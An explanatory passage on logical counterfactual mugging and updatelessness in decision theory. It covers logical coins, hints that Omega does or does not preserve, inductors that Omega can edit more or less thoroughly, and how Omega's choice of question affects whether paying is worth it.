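Someone who knows only the number's size should refuse, and so should someone who has tested it fully, but for someone in between, a policy of paying has positive value. With a fair coin, the obvious point to go back to is just before the toss. Here each row is a stage you might have reached, and none is clearly the right one to go back to. Open-minded updatelessness raises a similar question about which new information should change the prior.

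*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) explains why handling a logical coin is harder than ignoring an observation. With a physical coin, the agent can start with a complete table of what to do after each observation, and its later selves look up the answer. With a logical coin, the later selves know more mathematics than the early self that made the plan. The early self has to hand control to a more powerful program that it doesn't fully understand.

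*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) suggests a partial answer, which is that before choosing, you should learn everything that stays the same in Omega's hypothetical. In its example, a random bit has two equally likely results, and you pay $1 on one to win $2 on the other. You may first look at a hint that is right three times in four. Without the hint, paying is worth 50 cents on average. With it, you can commit to paying only when the hint points to the prize result. That commitment is worth $1.25 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 62.5 cents on average.

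The hint helps only if Omega keeps it the same when it imagines the other result. If the hint would change too, you should choose before looking. This rule is hard to apply to the large number, because a composite number can't become prime while keeping all its digits. You would have to know which of its properties Omega preserves, and there may be no natural way to decide which those are.

### When Omega rewards a way of thinking

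*Doubts about Updatelessness* also describes how an agent that already knows the digit might beat Omega. If the digit is even, the agent refuses to pay and keeps its $100. If the digit is odd, it adopts a policy of paying on even digits, which costs it nothing because it knows Omega won't ask for the $100. At Nesov's stakes, this averages $5,000 across odd and even digits, $50 more than always paying.

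The trick works if the agent, inside Omega's hypothetical, can still tell that the digit is really odd. Omega can try to prevent this by editing the agent's calculation, as in Nesov's version. But a logical inductor may calculate the same digit in many ways, including standard algorithms, encrypted ones, and ones that check their own results and report an error if anything has changed. To make all of them return the wrong digit without an error, Omega would have to alter more and more of mathematics.

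Suppose instead that Omega edits only the calculations it can recognise. The post compares two inductors, A and B, when the real digit is odd, which brings a prize. A calculates the digit in obscure ways that Omega misses, so the edited A still believes the digit is odd. It therefore expects a policy of paying to cost nothing and would pay, so Omega gives the real A its prize. B uses calculations that Omega can find and change. The edited B believes the digit is even and refuses to pay, so the real B gets nothing.

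A and B can believe the same thing about the real digit and make the same choice whenever Omega asks for money. They get different rewards because Omega can edit one of them more thoroughly than the other. The post concludes that the problem is unfair because it rewards what the post calls a "ritual of cognition" rather than what the agent does. It also suggests that logical coins have less to do with caring about impossible worlds than with influencing the calculation a predictor runs. That fits this example, since both inductors are trying to win real money in the actual world.

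### How did Omega choose the question?

Another commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* imagined Omega saying that it would have given you $100 if the second prime number were 4, but only if you would have given it $1 otherwise. The second prime is 3, so you would have to go back to a time when you barely understood what a prime was to find odds that make this offer attractive.

The commenter instead proposed working out how Omega came to choose that fact. One reply was that you shouldn't simply adopt Omega's own odds, because some of its offers are bad deals. You wouldn't want to give up $10 for $1 million in a world you had always thought incredibly unlikely, just because Omega had once thought it likely. The commenter came to agree that you probably shouldn't pay for "the second prime is 4", but still thought it mattered how Omega chose the fact.

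Suppose Omega searches for complicated false statements and makes offers only about those. You may be unable to tell whether a given statement is true, so you give it a probability of one half. But Omega never has to award a prize, and a policy of paying loses money every time. This is the mathematical equivalent of an Omega that offers the original bet only when it knows the coin will land tails.

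Suppose Omega's method is equally likely to select a true statement or a false one. The reply suggested that you might then pay even when the statement is an obvious contradiction, as part of a policy that does well on average. In a simple version from a commenter on *should logical probabilities be updateless too*, Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to check that a digit is odd or that it is even. You can know the digit without knowing which Omega will check. You would then win the prize in a world where the coin landed differently, which is possible even though the digit couldn't have been different.

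Another example from that discussion replaces the coin with a digit. Omega rewards you if the digit is 0, 2 or 5, numbers it picked because people have ten fingers. One participant would treat this as a 30 per cent chance, even for the tenth digit of pi, as long as they could verify how Omega chose the numbers. At Nesov's stakes, a policy of paying would then be worth $2,930.

Nesov's original post similarly suggests treating the position of the digit as random. If Omega might have picked either the 10,000th digit of pi or the 10,001st, then the first leads to a request for money and the second gives you a chance of the prize. Omega could have asked about either one without pi having different digits.

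Treating the choice of digit as random doesn't help if Omega was always going to use one particular digit. One participant in the discussion imagined a world whose program has the millionth digit of pi built into it. The person defending the random-choice view replied that you would then have to ask where the program came from. If nobody chose the digit and no other digit was ever possible, the odds are even only because you haven't calculated it. You then have to decide, again, how much to calculate before choosing a policy.
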